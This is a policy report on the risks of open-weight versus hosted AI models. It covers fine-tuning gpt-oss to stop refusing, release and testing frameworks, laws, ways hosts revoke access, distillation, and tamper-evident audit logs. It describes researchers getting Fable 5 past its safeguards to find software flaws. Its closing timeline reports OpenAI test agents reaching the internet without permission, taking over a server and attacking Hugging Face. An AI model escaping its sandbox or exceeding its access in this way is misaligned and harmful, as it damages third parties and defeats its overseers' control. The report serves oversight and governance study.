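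Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They imagined an attacker who had expert skills, specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. Acting as that attacker, they rewarded gpt-oss for answering harmful requests until it almost never refused, and found that it could keep its general scientific ability.

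They trained it further in biology, giving it a web browser and specialised material, including laboratory protocols with mistakes that another OpenAI model had inserted for it to find. They also trained it in hacking, using capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find hidden text.

The researchers compared the result with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. They used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to approximate what an attacker might get from a closed model by tricking it.

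On OpenAI's four biology tests, the modified gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the other three. In outside tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model with a browser. It was generally the strongest of the open models in biology, often by a small margin, but it did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

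OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High in both biology and hacking. Its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High either. OpenAI also found that another open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. The company accepted that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability, and went ahead.

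The comparison made gpt-oss look riskier than it was in one respect, because the researchers had not fine-tuned the rival open models or given them the same tools. An attacker could probably have got more out of those models than their scores suggest. Using o3 as a baseline made gpt-oss look safer than it was. OpenAI can cut off someone who tricks a hosted model but not someone who has downloaded gpt-oss, so two models with the same test scores can pose different risks. Wallace and colleagues did not claim to settle the overall risk, which OpenAI judged in a wider review that also considered the available safeguards.

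### A baseline that rises with every release

The comparison with other open models is also weak because it is a "moving target", as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel call it in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* They object that OpenAI chose its own standards and had no outside oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published open-weight models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests.

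Suppose any developer may publish a model that scores up to 3 points higher than the best open model on a test of dangerous biological knowledge. Ten releases could then raise the best open score by 30 points, even though every developer followed the rule. A careless developer can also raise the baseline by publishing a dangerous model without testing it. Its competitors can then truthfully say that their own models add little risk.

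Comparing a new model with those already available still makes sense for a single release decision. If an equally dangerous model is already on Hugging Face, publishing another does little extra harm, and withholding it deprives honest users. But if the whole industry follows this rule, nobody is responsible for the combined harm of all the releases.

A fixed limit would avoid this. OpenAI's first question works as one, because the definition of High does not change when a competitor publishes something, but it applies only to OpenAI. Özcan and colleagues warned in July 2025 that one company could freely publish, after minimal testing, a model that another considered too dangerous to release. They proposed common tiers, with stricter conditions for more capable models.

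### From test results to a release decision

In November 2026, Tse and colleagues published a framework intended to give open-weight developers a common procedure. Developers would test, as OpenAI did, what a well-resourced attacker could get out of the model after fine-tuning it. They would also set the danger threshold lower than for a closed model, because they lose control of an open model once it is published.

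The developer would then weigh the danger against society's ability to withstand it. Compulsory screening of DNA orders, for instance, would make a model with some biological skill less dangerous. The result puts the model in one of three zones:

| Zone | Judgement | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is broadly acceptable, even from versions that other people have modified. | Publish the weights. |
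| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with further measures. | Release in stages, or limit access to vetted researchers or an API while considering publication. |
| Red | The model crosses a line set in advance for a particular danger, such as biological weapons. | Suspend the release and evaluate again. |

Tse and colleagues give GLM-5.3 as an example of a cautious release. Citing the risk of misuse, Z.ai first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings. It then widened access and opened the API, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

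The procedure leaves a lot to the developer's judgement. Tse and colleagues recommend weighing all the factors together, without a separate test for each, so two companies could put the same model in different zones. Society's resilience is also a hard factor to use when anyone can download the weights. A country that screens DNA orders may be able to cope with a model that its neighbour cannot, but the developer can't publish the weights in only one country.

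The rising baseline is also a problem for the proposal by Tse and colleagues, which would require the most testing for open models that exceed the best closed ones and only light testing for those well below them. As closed models improve, an open model with the same abilities moves from the first group to the second without becoming any less dangerous. To partly address this, the proposal would have developers periodically review whether a series of releases has changed the appropriate threshold.

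Zhang's taxonomy, published in August 2026, would make developers state before testing which attackers they have in mind, including each attacker's technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, equipment and infrastructure, money and available time. Medical researchers similarly publish their plan for analysing a trial before they see the results, which makes it harder to change the question afterwards. The taxonomy would not decide a release by itself, and Zhang leaves the acceptable level of risk to future work.

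OpenAI's definition of High capability in biology concerns beginners, but in the gpt-oss tests its researchers played an expert attacker with a large budget. They treated the result partly as an upper limit on how much a beginner could gain. That is reasonable, but a developer that tested only with beginners might report a much lower risk for the same model. If both developers had described their attackers in Zhang's terms, a reader could see why the results differed.

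Better descriptions can't solve the main problem with testing. Zhang cites David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. The same month, Anthropic said that even after extensive tests it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help a moderately resourced state programme develop weapons of mass destruction.

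So for the strongest models, tests may often be inconclusive. Whether the weights are public then matters again, because a developer can withdraw a model only if its weights haven't been published.

### Who would have to test

In his July 2026 post for Anthropic, Amodei wanted compulsory tests of sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks. He welcomed industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. He gave no threshold for "sufficiently capable", so it is unclear which models would have to be tested.

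Amodei also accepted that testing would have to be global to work, so the Chinese government would have to take part. He thinks that may be possible with testing for biological weapons risks, since those weapons threaten China too.

Testing could also lead to more open models. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* notes that the leading American developers want antitrust protection so they can cooperate against security threats. It proposes that Congress grant this protection only to developers that commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model has passed an independent risk evaluation.

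OpenAI's method is to remove a model's safeguards before testing it, so the results describe the model that an attacker would have. This answers the common objection that testing an open model is pointless because an attacker can remove its safeguards afterwards. MacCarthy replies instead that people can also strip the safeguards from closed models, through fine-tuning or distillation, but that doesn't answer the objection, because the tested model would still differ from the one the attacker uses.

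Compulsory tests also need a consequence for failure. MacCarthy would ban models that fail and enforce the ban through companies such as Hugging Face and the large cloud providers. To reach foreign developers, he would make passing the tests a condition of access to the American market. His proposal goes much further than any rule now in force in the United States.

### What current rules use as their dividing line

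Lawmakers and officials disagree on what should trigger a rule: whether the weights are public, what the model can do, or how someone deploys it.

| Rule | Status in late 2026 | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Published weights and an open licence, for an exemption from some paperwork; capability, for safety duties |
| US Executive Order 14409 | In force, but testing is voluntary | Capability in hacking |
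| US testing framework of August 2026 | Voluntary and unpublished | Capability, reportedly for closed models only |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US) | Bill | Capability |
| US "kill switch" proposal | Not law | Deployment |
| China's measures on generative AI services | In force since 2023 | Deployment as a service |
| China's export controls of October 2026 | Draft | Type of technology and deployment abroad, with an exemption for what is already public |

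Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators and to give information to companies that build on the model. It exempts a developer from both duties if the model has a free and open-source licence and its weights, architecture and instructions for use are public. A developer that publishes weights but restricts commercial use, as Moonshot does with Kimi K3.1 Pro, may not meet the licence condition. Developers of open models must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

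The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Whether or not the weights are public, the developer of such a model must report serious incidents, maintain cybersecurity protections and evaluate the model, including by simulating attacks. Tse and colleagues note that a company that modifies someone else's model can also take on a developer's duties if it significantly changes the model's capabilities or risks.

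The safety duties therefore depend on capability, but capability is usually estimated roughly, from the amount of computation used in training. A developer can know that figure before testing begins, and it is harder to dispute than a test score. But among models below the same threshold, a small one trained with better methods may be more dangerous than a large one. Some duties also suit closed models better, because the developer of an open model can test it before release but has no reliable way to learn about incidents on other people's machines. According to Özcan and colleagues' 2025 report, the EU's voluntary code of practice allows for this by encouraging developers of open models to concentrate on safeguards before release, documentation and warnings to users.

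**The United States.** President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), does not mention open or closed weights. It directs officials to develop a classified set of tests of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models cross the threshold. Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval. Because the threshold concerns only hacking, the order would not cover a model that was dangerous in biology but poor at hacking.

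Officials narrowed the scope further in the detailed framework. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the version they showed companies on 4 August applied only to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but did not clearly define those capabilities or risks. During the 30 days, companies would have to limit their own employees' access to the model and keep detailed logs of who used it.

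The exemption covers Chinese open-weight models as well as American ones, people familiar with the meeting told The Straits Times in *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. A practical reason, according to a source quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), is that companies submit models to stay on good terms with the US government, and "China doesn't care about that." Officials were separately discussing limits on the use of Chinese models.

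The exemption may not last. At the same meeting, officials said they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models (Mitchell, *SCOOP*, 2026). By 13 August, the White House was reportedly preparing to extend it (PYMNTS, *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back*, 2026). But the government had still not published the framework on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026), so outsiders could not check which models it covered.

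The Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026) defends the exemption by arguing that open and closed models have different life cycles, so putting both through the same checkpoint would create paperwork without protecting people equally. The life cycles do differ, but since nobody can recall published weights, this seems a better reason to test open models more carefully. As reported, the framework also lets a company avoid review of a powerful model by planning to publish it.

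Trump and the leaders of six companies then signed a one-page accord on 29 September. The companies promised internal controls, outside audits and risk reviews, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the signatories (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) agreed to hire external auditors by the end of December. The promises apply only to the companies that signed, so they do not bind Moonshot or DeepSeek.

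Proposals in Congress draw the line differently. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). The ban is based on capability, and it depends heavily on how the authorities would test for those traits. The compulsory kill switch that lawmakers proposed in July concerns deployment. A developer could fit one to a model on its own servers, but could not rely on it in a copy that someone else can modify.

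China's 2023 measures on generative AI services apply to both open and closed models. They deal mainly with content, intellectual property and users' rights, as Özcan and colleagues describe, and less with tests for dangerous abilities.

The export controls that China proposed on 16 October 2026 focus more on where technology goes. They list 23 AI technologies and would restrict the deployment of certain models overseas, but not foreigners' access to them through websites, apps or APIs, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Technology that is already public through open-source releases or research papers would be exempt, and other open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The draft therefore makes publication a reason to relax controls, even on technology that would need a licence if it were private.

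## Whether access can be withdrawn in practice

The main argument for keeping weights private is that the developer can then cut off a user or withdraw a model. The protection this gives depends on how soon someone notices misuse, how quickly the host can act, and whether it can cut off the right people. Three events in 2026 tested this, two at Anthropic and one at Z.ai.

### How a host cuts someone off

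Every request to a hosted model includes some proof of who sent it. A person using a chat application logs in to an account, and a program using the API sends a key, a long string of characters that works like a password. The host's servers check the account or key before passing the request to the model. The host can therefore revoke access by marking the account or key as invalid, and the next request made with it fails, wherever the user is.

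When a host closes an account, the user can open another under a new name unless the host checks identities, for instance by asking for a company registration or a passport. Stricter checks make a ban harder to evade, but they turn away some honest users and leave the host holding more personal data. If a customer's access key is stolen, cancelling it blocks the thief but also stops the customer's software until the customer installs a new key.

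Hosts can also sort users into tiers, which lets them take away a dangerous ability and leave the user with the rest of the model. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for defensive security work. Claude Fable 5 was for general use. Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check what users ask and what the model answers, keep Fable 5 from handling certain requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and distillation, which go to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both make organisations register before using the models that are best at exploiting security flaws.

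The broadest way to withdraw access is to stop serving the model. This is technically simple, but it affects everyone who has built something on the model. Any cloud companies that also sell access to it have to stop too.

### Misuse before the cut-off

A host can only revoke access after it has found a reason to, and misuse continues until then. If someone misuses a model at a steady rate, the total is easy to work out:

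Exposure = rate of misuse × (time to detect it + time to cut it off)

Suppose a fraudster uses a hosted model to write 400 scam messages a day. If the host takes 10 days to notice and another 2 to close the account, the fraudster gets 400 × (10 + 2) = 4,800 messages. Closing the account as soon as the host noticed would reduce the total only to 4,000. Noticing in 2 days would reduce it to 1,600, even if closing the account still took 2 more, so this host should spend its money on detection.

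Detection has its own drawbacks. Anthropic keeps customers' data from Fable 5 for 30 days so that it can study attempts to get past the safeguards. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says this policy "carries real costs for us with customers".

If the same fraudster used a downloaded model, nobody could stop them by closing an account, and they could write 146,000 messages in a year unless the police or someone else intervened. Closing an account on a hosted model also does little if the fraudster can easily get another. If they return the next day and the host again takes 12 days to notice and act, they can work 12 days out of every 13.

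The formula suits repeated misuse, such as fraud or spam, better than harm from a single act. PocketOS's agent deleted the company's data in nine seconds, and a poisoner who has one working recipe may never need the account again.

### The shutdown of June 2026

Anthropic received a letter from the US government at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, three days after launching Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Commerce Department now required an export licence before the company could make either model available to any foreign national, whether abroad or inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers the same evening, but its other models kept working.

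The order did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but the company did so because it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A host may know a user's email address, payment card and approximate location, but none of these establishes citizenship. It may be unable to distinguish a French engineer in Texas from an American colleague, and if their employer's software sends all its requests with one key, it may not even know that they are two people. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide to the order, suggests that AI developers and their customers consider whether they need internal checks on users' nationality.

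Anthropic could withdraw the models within hours, but it could not withdraw them only from non-Americans. More thorough identity checks would have let it keep serving Americans, but would have required collecting proof of citizenship from everyone in advance in case a government asked for it.

Nobody had reported an attack. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker models. Many of them, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the demonstration code. If Anthropic is right, an attacker could still do the same work with another model after the shutdown. The company had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but the government's letter contained no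 details that would let outsiders judge the claim.

Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. It lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services on 1 July. Customers who bought Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait for Anthropic to restore it there.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic could apply the classifier to every user at once, which is an advantage of hosting. A narrower response than a shutdown was therefore possible, but the classifier did not exist on the first evening, so the government would have had to leave Fable 5 running while Anthropic built it.

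Anthropic objected to the recall of a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Many of them could switch to Opus 4.8 with some loss of quality, and few businesses can have depended on a model that was three days old. The same order against a model that hospitals and banks had used for a year would have done far more damage.

Foreign governments noticed how little warning their citizens had. At the G7 summit in June, French president Emmanuel Macron said that if the United States could "turn off the switch" from one day to the next, both the economies building on American AI and American AI companies would suffer. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that the order came in an unpublished letter and never appeared in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal.

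The power to withdraw a hosted model also gives a government leverage over its developer. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Commerce officials lifted the controls once Anthropic had made several promises about security, including earlier access to new models for testing, quick notice of serious ways around its safeguards, and computing power for government research. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests, Fortune (2026) reported.

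The administration had been in a dispute with Anthropic since February, when the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that some people saw the order as further punishment. Others thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by advertising how dangerous its models were. Neither explanation has been proved, but users abroad lost access to the models whatever the reason. Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wants a law to set out a transparent and fair process for doing so.

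A company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers would not have lost it through a letter to the developer, but it still faces legal risk. The National Law Review article warns that American businesses can break export rules through the way they work with Chinese models, and that those models are subject to another government's decisions.

### Outsiders inside Mythos Preview

Anthropic knew at once in June that it had to act, but two months earlier it had apparently been unaware of any problem. According to The Next Web, it announced Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, on 7 April but withheld it from general release because of its hacking abilities. Only Glasswing partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, were supposed to have access.

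Two weeks after Anthropic announced its Mythos model, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access on the day of the announcement and had used the model regularly since. They gained access through one of Anthropic's outside vendors. On 23 April, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* that the group reportedly still had access.

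Anthropic said it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access", which suggests that it learned of the group from journalists. If so, Anthropic took at least two weeks to detect the intrusion, and might have taken much longer if nobody had talked to the press.

The group reportedly avoided hacking tasks so that it wouldn't be detected. Monitoring for harmful requests is unlikely to catch someone who asks harmless questions through a working login, so the host has to notice that the login belongs to someone else. In the exposure formula, the detection time was long, but the rate of misuse was close to zero, as far as anyone has reported. Criminals who had started hacking on the first day might have done serious damage, though Anthropic's monitoring would also have had more harmful requests to detect.

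The incident also exposed a weakness in vetting, which is that Anthropic approves organisations rather than the individuals who use the model. David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, which made a leak almost inevitable. But a vetted programme must include many people to help defenders much. Mozilla used a preview of Mythos to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser. Each new partner can repair more software, but also adds employees and contractors whose logins an outsider might use.

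Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, said in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) that "access controls are a policy, not an architecture", and that policies fail. This fairly describes how the group got in, but leaves out what Anthropic could do next. The reports describe people using a hosted model, not copying its weights. Every answer still came from a server they did not control, so Anthropic could cancel the login once it had found it. The company said it had no sign that the activity had spread beyond the vendor. Lindner assumed that if a random online forum had access, China must have had it too, but he offered no direct evidence.

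### Two weeks of vetted access to GLM-5.3

On 14 August Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company used the delay to test the safeguards and give selected security partners access in controlled environments. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the AI governance organisation Concordia AI, said that to his knowledge no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

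noze's *GLM-5.3* records that Z.ai published the weights on Hugging Face on 25 August, three days before the deadline. In the 11 days before publication, Z.ai could, like a closed developer, have banned a partner, changed a filter or, if the tests had gone badly, cancelled the release.

The model's Hugging Face record, *GLM-5.3*, shows that anyone could download the file without approval. According to noze, the site had counted 94,403 downloads by 2 September. One user or automated system can download a file many times, so this is not a count of people. But even a few thousand separate copies would be far too many for Z.ai to track down, and other people had already published their own compressed versions.

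The delay did give defenders some time. Z.ai's public ledger listed 2,436 vulnerabilities that its models had found in 269 open-source projects, including parts of Linux. A partner with early access could start fixing its own software before attackers could download the model. But two weeks is short for this work, because small teams or volunteers maintain many open-source projects, and after they write a fix, every organisation that uses the software still has to install it.

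Vetting partners only before publication also gives a developer less control than vetting them for as long as they have access. Anthropic could still remove a Glasswing partner a year later. Z.ai's partners had special access only until everyone else could download the model, and after that Z.ai could no longer cut them off from it. The advantage of publishing the model is that a hospital or company that downloaded GLM-5.3 can keep using it even if Z.ai closes, raises its prices or receives an order from Beijing.

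### What closing an account leaves behind

Even when a host finds the right account and closes it at once, the user keeps every answer the model has already given. Someone who used the model to write malware still has the malware, and a competitor with enough saved answers can distil the model into one of its own.

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic alleged in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distil Claude through over 16 million exchanges, breaking its terms of service and regional restrictions. The average was about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy but honest customer could easily reach. Closing one account would have had little effect, so Anthropic had to recognise that thousands of accounts were connected to stop the operation.

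Closing all of the accounts would still not have recovered the 16 million answers. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish model weights, so some of the abilities that Anthropic had offered only through accounts may now be in files that anyone can download. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the answers helped, because the developers also have their own data and training methods. The accusation comes from a competitor, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) presented it as Anthropic's claim.

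Revoking access doesn't take back the answers a competitor has already collected, so a host has to make distillation harder while it is happening. One way is to divert suspected distillation requests from Fable 5 to a weaker model, so that the competitor learns from the weaker model's answers. This works only if the classifier that flags these requests can distinguish a competitor's questions from those of ordinary customers.

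Theft of the weights is worse for the developer than distillation, because the thief gets the model itself rather than an imitation that may lack some of its abilities. The thief can run it elsewhere without the developer's accounts, keys or classifiers. If the developer discovers the theft, it can warn likely victims and improve its security, but it cannot switch off the stolen copy, and withdrawing the model from paying customers would not stop the thief from using it.

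### Control points after publication

Once weights are public, anyone who wants to limit their use has to intervene elsewhere. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, published by the legal publication Lawfare, argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints, which are places where many users depend on a few companies. The main candidates are the sites that distribute weights, the companies that host models, and chip suppliers. A licence can add legal obligations at any of them.

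Removing a file from a download site such as Hugging Face, or making people ask for access to it, is most useful in the first hours, before many others have copied it. Such limits would also affect many ordinary developers. Just Security reports that Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of Hugging Face downloads over the past year, and says that these models spread in ways far harder to contain than physical supply chains.

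**Hosts and cloud providers.** Many users of the largest open models depend on a host, which could refuse to serve them. The National Law Review article reports that in mid-2026 Chinese models handled roughly 61 per cent of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that sends users' requests to different models. A government could require such companies to check their customers, close accounts used for attacks, or drop a model completely.

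*Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes stronger measures under discussion in the United States. Congress or the administration could make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models, impose sanctions, or put Chinese developers on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American companies need a licence to supply. Listing a developer might discourage its next release, but the models it has already published would keep working.

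Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* asks how a complete ban would apply to an American company running a Chinese model on its own servers, to a model that an American start-up had improved, or to a modified version hosted in Europe. It recommends that regulators and prosecutors concentrate on harmful conduct. Requiring hosts to close accounts used for attacks would fit that advice and avoid most of these questions, but it would not stop attackers who use hosts that ignore the rule or who run models on their own hardware.

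The licence for GLM-5.3 follows the MIT licence, one of the most permissive in software, almost word for word, but adds one condition. A company that sells access to models as a service, and whose corporate group takes in more than $10 billion over any 12 months, must pass a Z.ai security review before using the model commercially. Z.ai decides what the review covers. A smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, comes under the ordinary MIT licence.

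The condition gives Z.ai some influence over the largest cloud companies, which have assets and reputations to lose in a lawsuit. These companies are also among the most likely to already have good security teams. A small host is exempt even if it checks nothing about its customers, and so is anyone who runs the model privately. Reviewing every host would improve safety more, but Z.ai would then have to inspect hundreds of small businesses.

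Limits on the supply of advanced chips can reduce the rate of misuse even when nobody can detect it or cut it off, because running a model for many users at once takes a lot of computing power. These limits matter most for operations that need many copies of a large model, such as a state hacking campaign, and least for someone who needs only a few answers or can run a compressed copy on modest hardware.

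The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China for years, and American Action Forum notes that its controls have expanded to cover remote cloud computing, which lets foreigners use chips without importing them. But the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that China gets around the chip controls through the cloud, and also buys large volumes of advanced AI chips legally. GLM-5.3 came with instructions for running it on Ascend processors, an alternative to NVIDIA's, so its users don't all need American-designed chips.

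A July 2026 article in Lawfare calls the chip controls "a cautionary tale" and reports that the gap between Chinese and American models had narrowed after three years of tightening restrictions. This does not prove that the controls failed, because the gap might have narrowed faster without them. The article also argues that denying people access to American models can speed their move to Chinese open-weight ones. A foreign company that lost Fable 5 for 19 days in the June shutdown may now want an open-weight model in reserve, and the next shutdown would have less effect on any customer who has one.

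## What audit logs record, and whether anyone acts on them

A host usually discovers misuse from its logs. Both closed developers and companies that run open-weight models can keep logs, but logs help little if nobody reads them or if readers misjudge what they see, as happened at OpenAI in the summer of 2026.

### What a useful log contains

For a chatbot, a log entry might hold the time, the customer's account, the model's version, the request, the answer, and whether a filter stepped in. An agent needs a fuller log because it also takes actions. Suppose a company's agent pays an invoice and the money goes to a stranger. An investigator would have several questions:

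| Question | What the log has to contain |
|---|---|
| Who started the task? | The user's account, and any other agent that passed the task on |
| Which system acted? | The model's version, its standing instructions and the filters in force |
| What did it do? | Each tool it used, with the payee and the amount, and the tool's reply |
| Did it have permission? | The token it presented, and the name of anyone who approved the payment |
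| Why did it pay that account? | The documents the model had read, and any reasoning it wrote before acting |

Different parties hold different parts of this record. The company has the agent's instructions, the bank has the payment record and, if someone else hosts the model, the host has the model's inputs and outputs. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own hardware holds those too. Investigators can match the parts more easily if every entry includes the same task number. Police, regulators and researchers see only what the holders choose to show them, unless a law entitles them to more.

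A log detailed enough for an investigation also contains a lot of private information. If a hospital's AI agent summarises patients' notes, a full log duplicates those notes, and a thief who couldn't access the medical records might still be able to access the log. A log with only times, accounts and tool names would protect patients better. It would still show that an AI agent had deleted a database, but not that someone had asked a chatbot for a nerve agent recipe.

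One compromise is to have software scan every conversation and let staff open only those it flags, while a second log records who opened each one. Another is to delete the text early and keep the times and account names for longer. However, some misuse is discovered only months later, when the text may already be gone.

### How a hash tree exposes changes

A tamper-evident log usually uses a hash tree to reveal later edits. A hash function turns any piece of data into a short string of fixed length, called a hash (32 bytes in the widely used SHA-256 standard). Changing a single letter of the data produces a very different hash. The method works because it is impractical to find two different entries with the same hash.

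In a log with eight entries, for example, the software hashes each entry. It then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves four hashes. Repeating this leaves two, then one, called the root. The root depends on all eight entries, so changing any of them changes the root.

Suppose the operator gave an auditor the root last month, and the auditor now wants to check that entry 3 was in the log at that time. The operator sends entry 3 and three hashes: h₄, h₁₂ (the hash of the first pair) and h₅₋₈ (the hash covering the last four entries). The auditor hashes entry 3 to get h₃ and then works upwards:

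1. Hash h₃ with h₄ to get h₃₄.
2. Hash h₁₂ with h₃₄ to get h₁₋₄.
3. Hash h₁₋₄ with h₅₋₈ to get the root.

If the result matches last month's root, entry 3 was in the log and nobody has changed it since. The auditor has not seen the other seven entries, which helps with privacy.

Doubling the length of the log adds one hash to the proof, so the proof for a log with *n* entries needs log₂ *n* hashes. A log with 8 (2³) entries needs three, and a log with 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries needs twenty, which take up only 640 bytes.

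The auditor must already hold the root for this to work. If the operator has the only copy, it can change an entry, rebuild the tree and present the new root as the old one. It can also change entries before it hands over a root that covers them, so it should hand roots over often. It could also give two auditors different roots, which they would discover only by comparing them.

A hash tree cannot prove that the operator recorded every event, or that an entry was true when the software wrote it. An operator that switched off logging for an hour would still have a valid tree of everything else. Outside records can expose some gaps. For example, if the agent's log lists 40 payments and the bank's lists 41, the agent's log is missing one. Hashes can also help prove which model ran, but a log alone is not enough.

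### Logging duties in law

The European Union's AI Act has detailed logging rules only for "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications or decides who gets a loan. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can spot risks and monitor how the systems work in use. The Act lists specific log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who checked the result. For other high-risk systems, the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) has to work out which events matter.

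Articles 19 and 26 of the Act require the provider and the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to each keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose. This must be at least six months unless another law, particularly on data protection, requires something different. An authority can demand the provider's logs under Article 21 if it gives reasons. Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor the system, and to stop using it and alert the authorities if they have reason to think it presents a risk. These articles do not require the logs to be tamper-evident.

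A bank that builds a high-risk system on an open-weight model has the same duties as one that uses a closed model. As of late 2026, neither has to comply. The first of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems classed as high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products the EU already regulates, such as medical devices.

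Even then, the rules will not cover many of the cases that worry AI safety researchers. The Act does not treat an ordinary chatbot as a high-risk system, and it exempts testing before a product goes on the market. OpenAI was doing that kind of testing when its agents broke into Hugging Face. Some older laws already apply. In the United States, the security rule for electronic health records requires hospitals to "record and examine" activity in the systems that hold those records, whatever software they use.

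### Three alerts at OpenAI

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 tested how well a closed developer acts on its own logs. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with a test called ExploitGym, in which the agents were supposed to have no internet access. Both companies later published accounts, which give this sequence:

| Date | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team notices agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. | |
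| 27 June | A first alert leads responders to an ExploitGym run. On-call staff advise that they need not stop it. | |
| 5 July | A second alert follows an outage. Responders find that agents have taken control of an internal server, and shut it down. | |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume. | |
| 9–13 July | Agents get out again and attack Hugging Face. | Staff detect the intrusion and contain it on 13 July. |
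| 16 July | | The company announces the intrusion without knowing whose model was responsible. |
| 19 July | A third alert leads responders to start stopping the tests. | |
| 20 July | Investigators link their agents to the intrusion. | OpenAI informs the company. |

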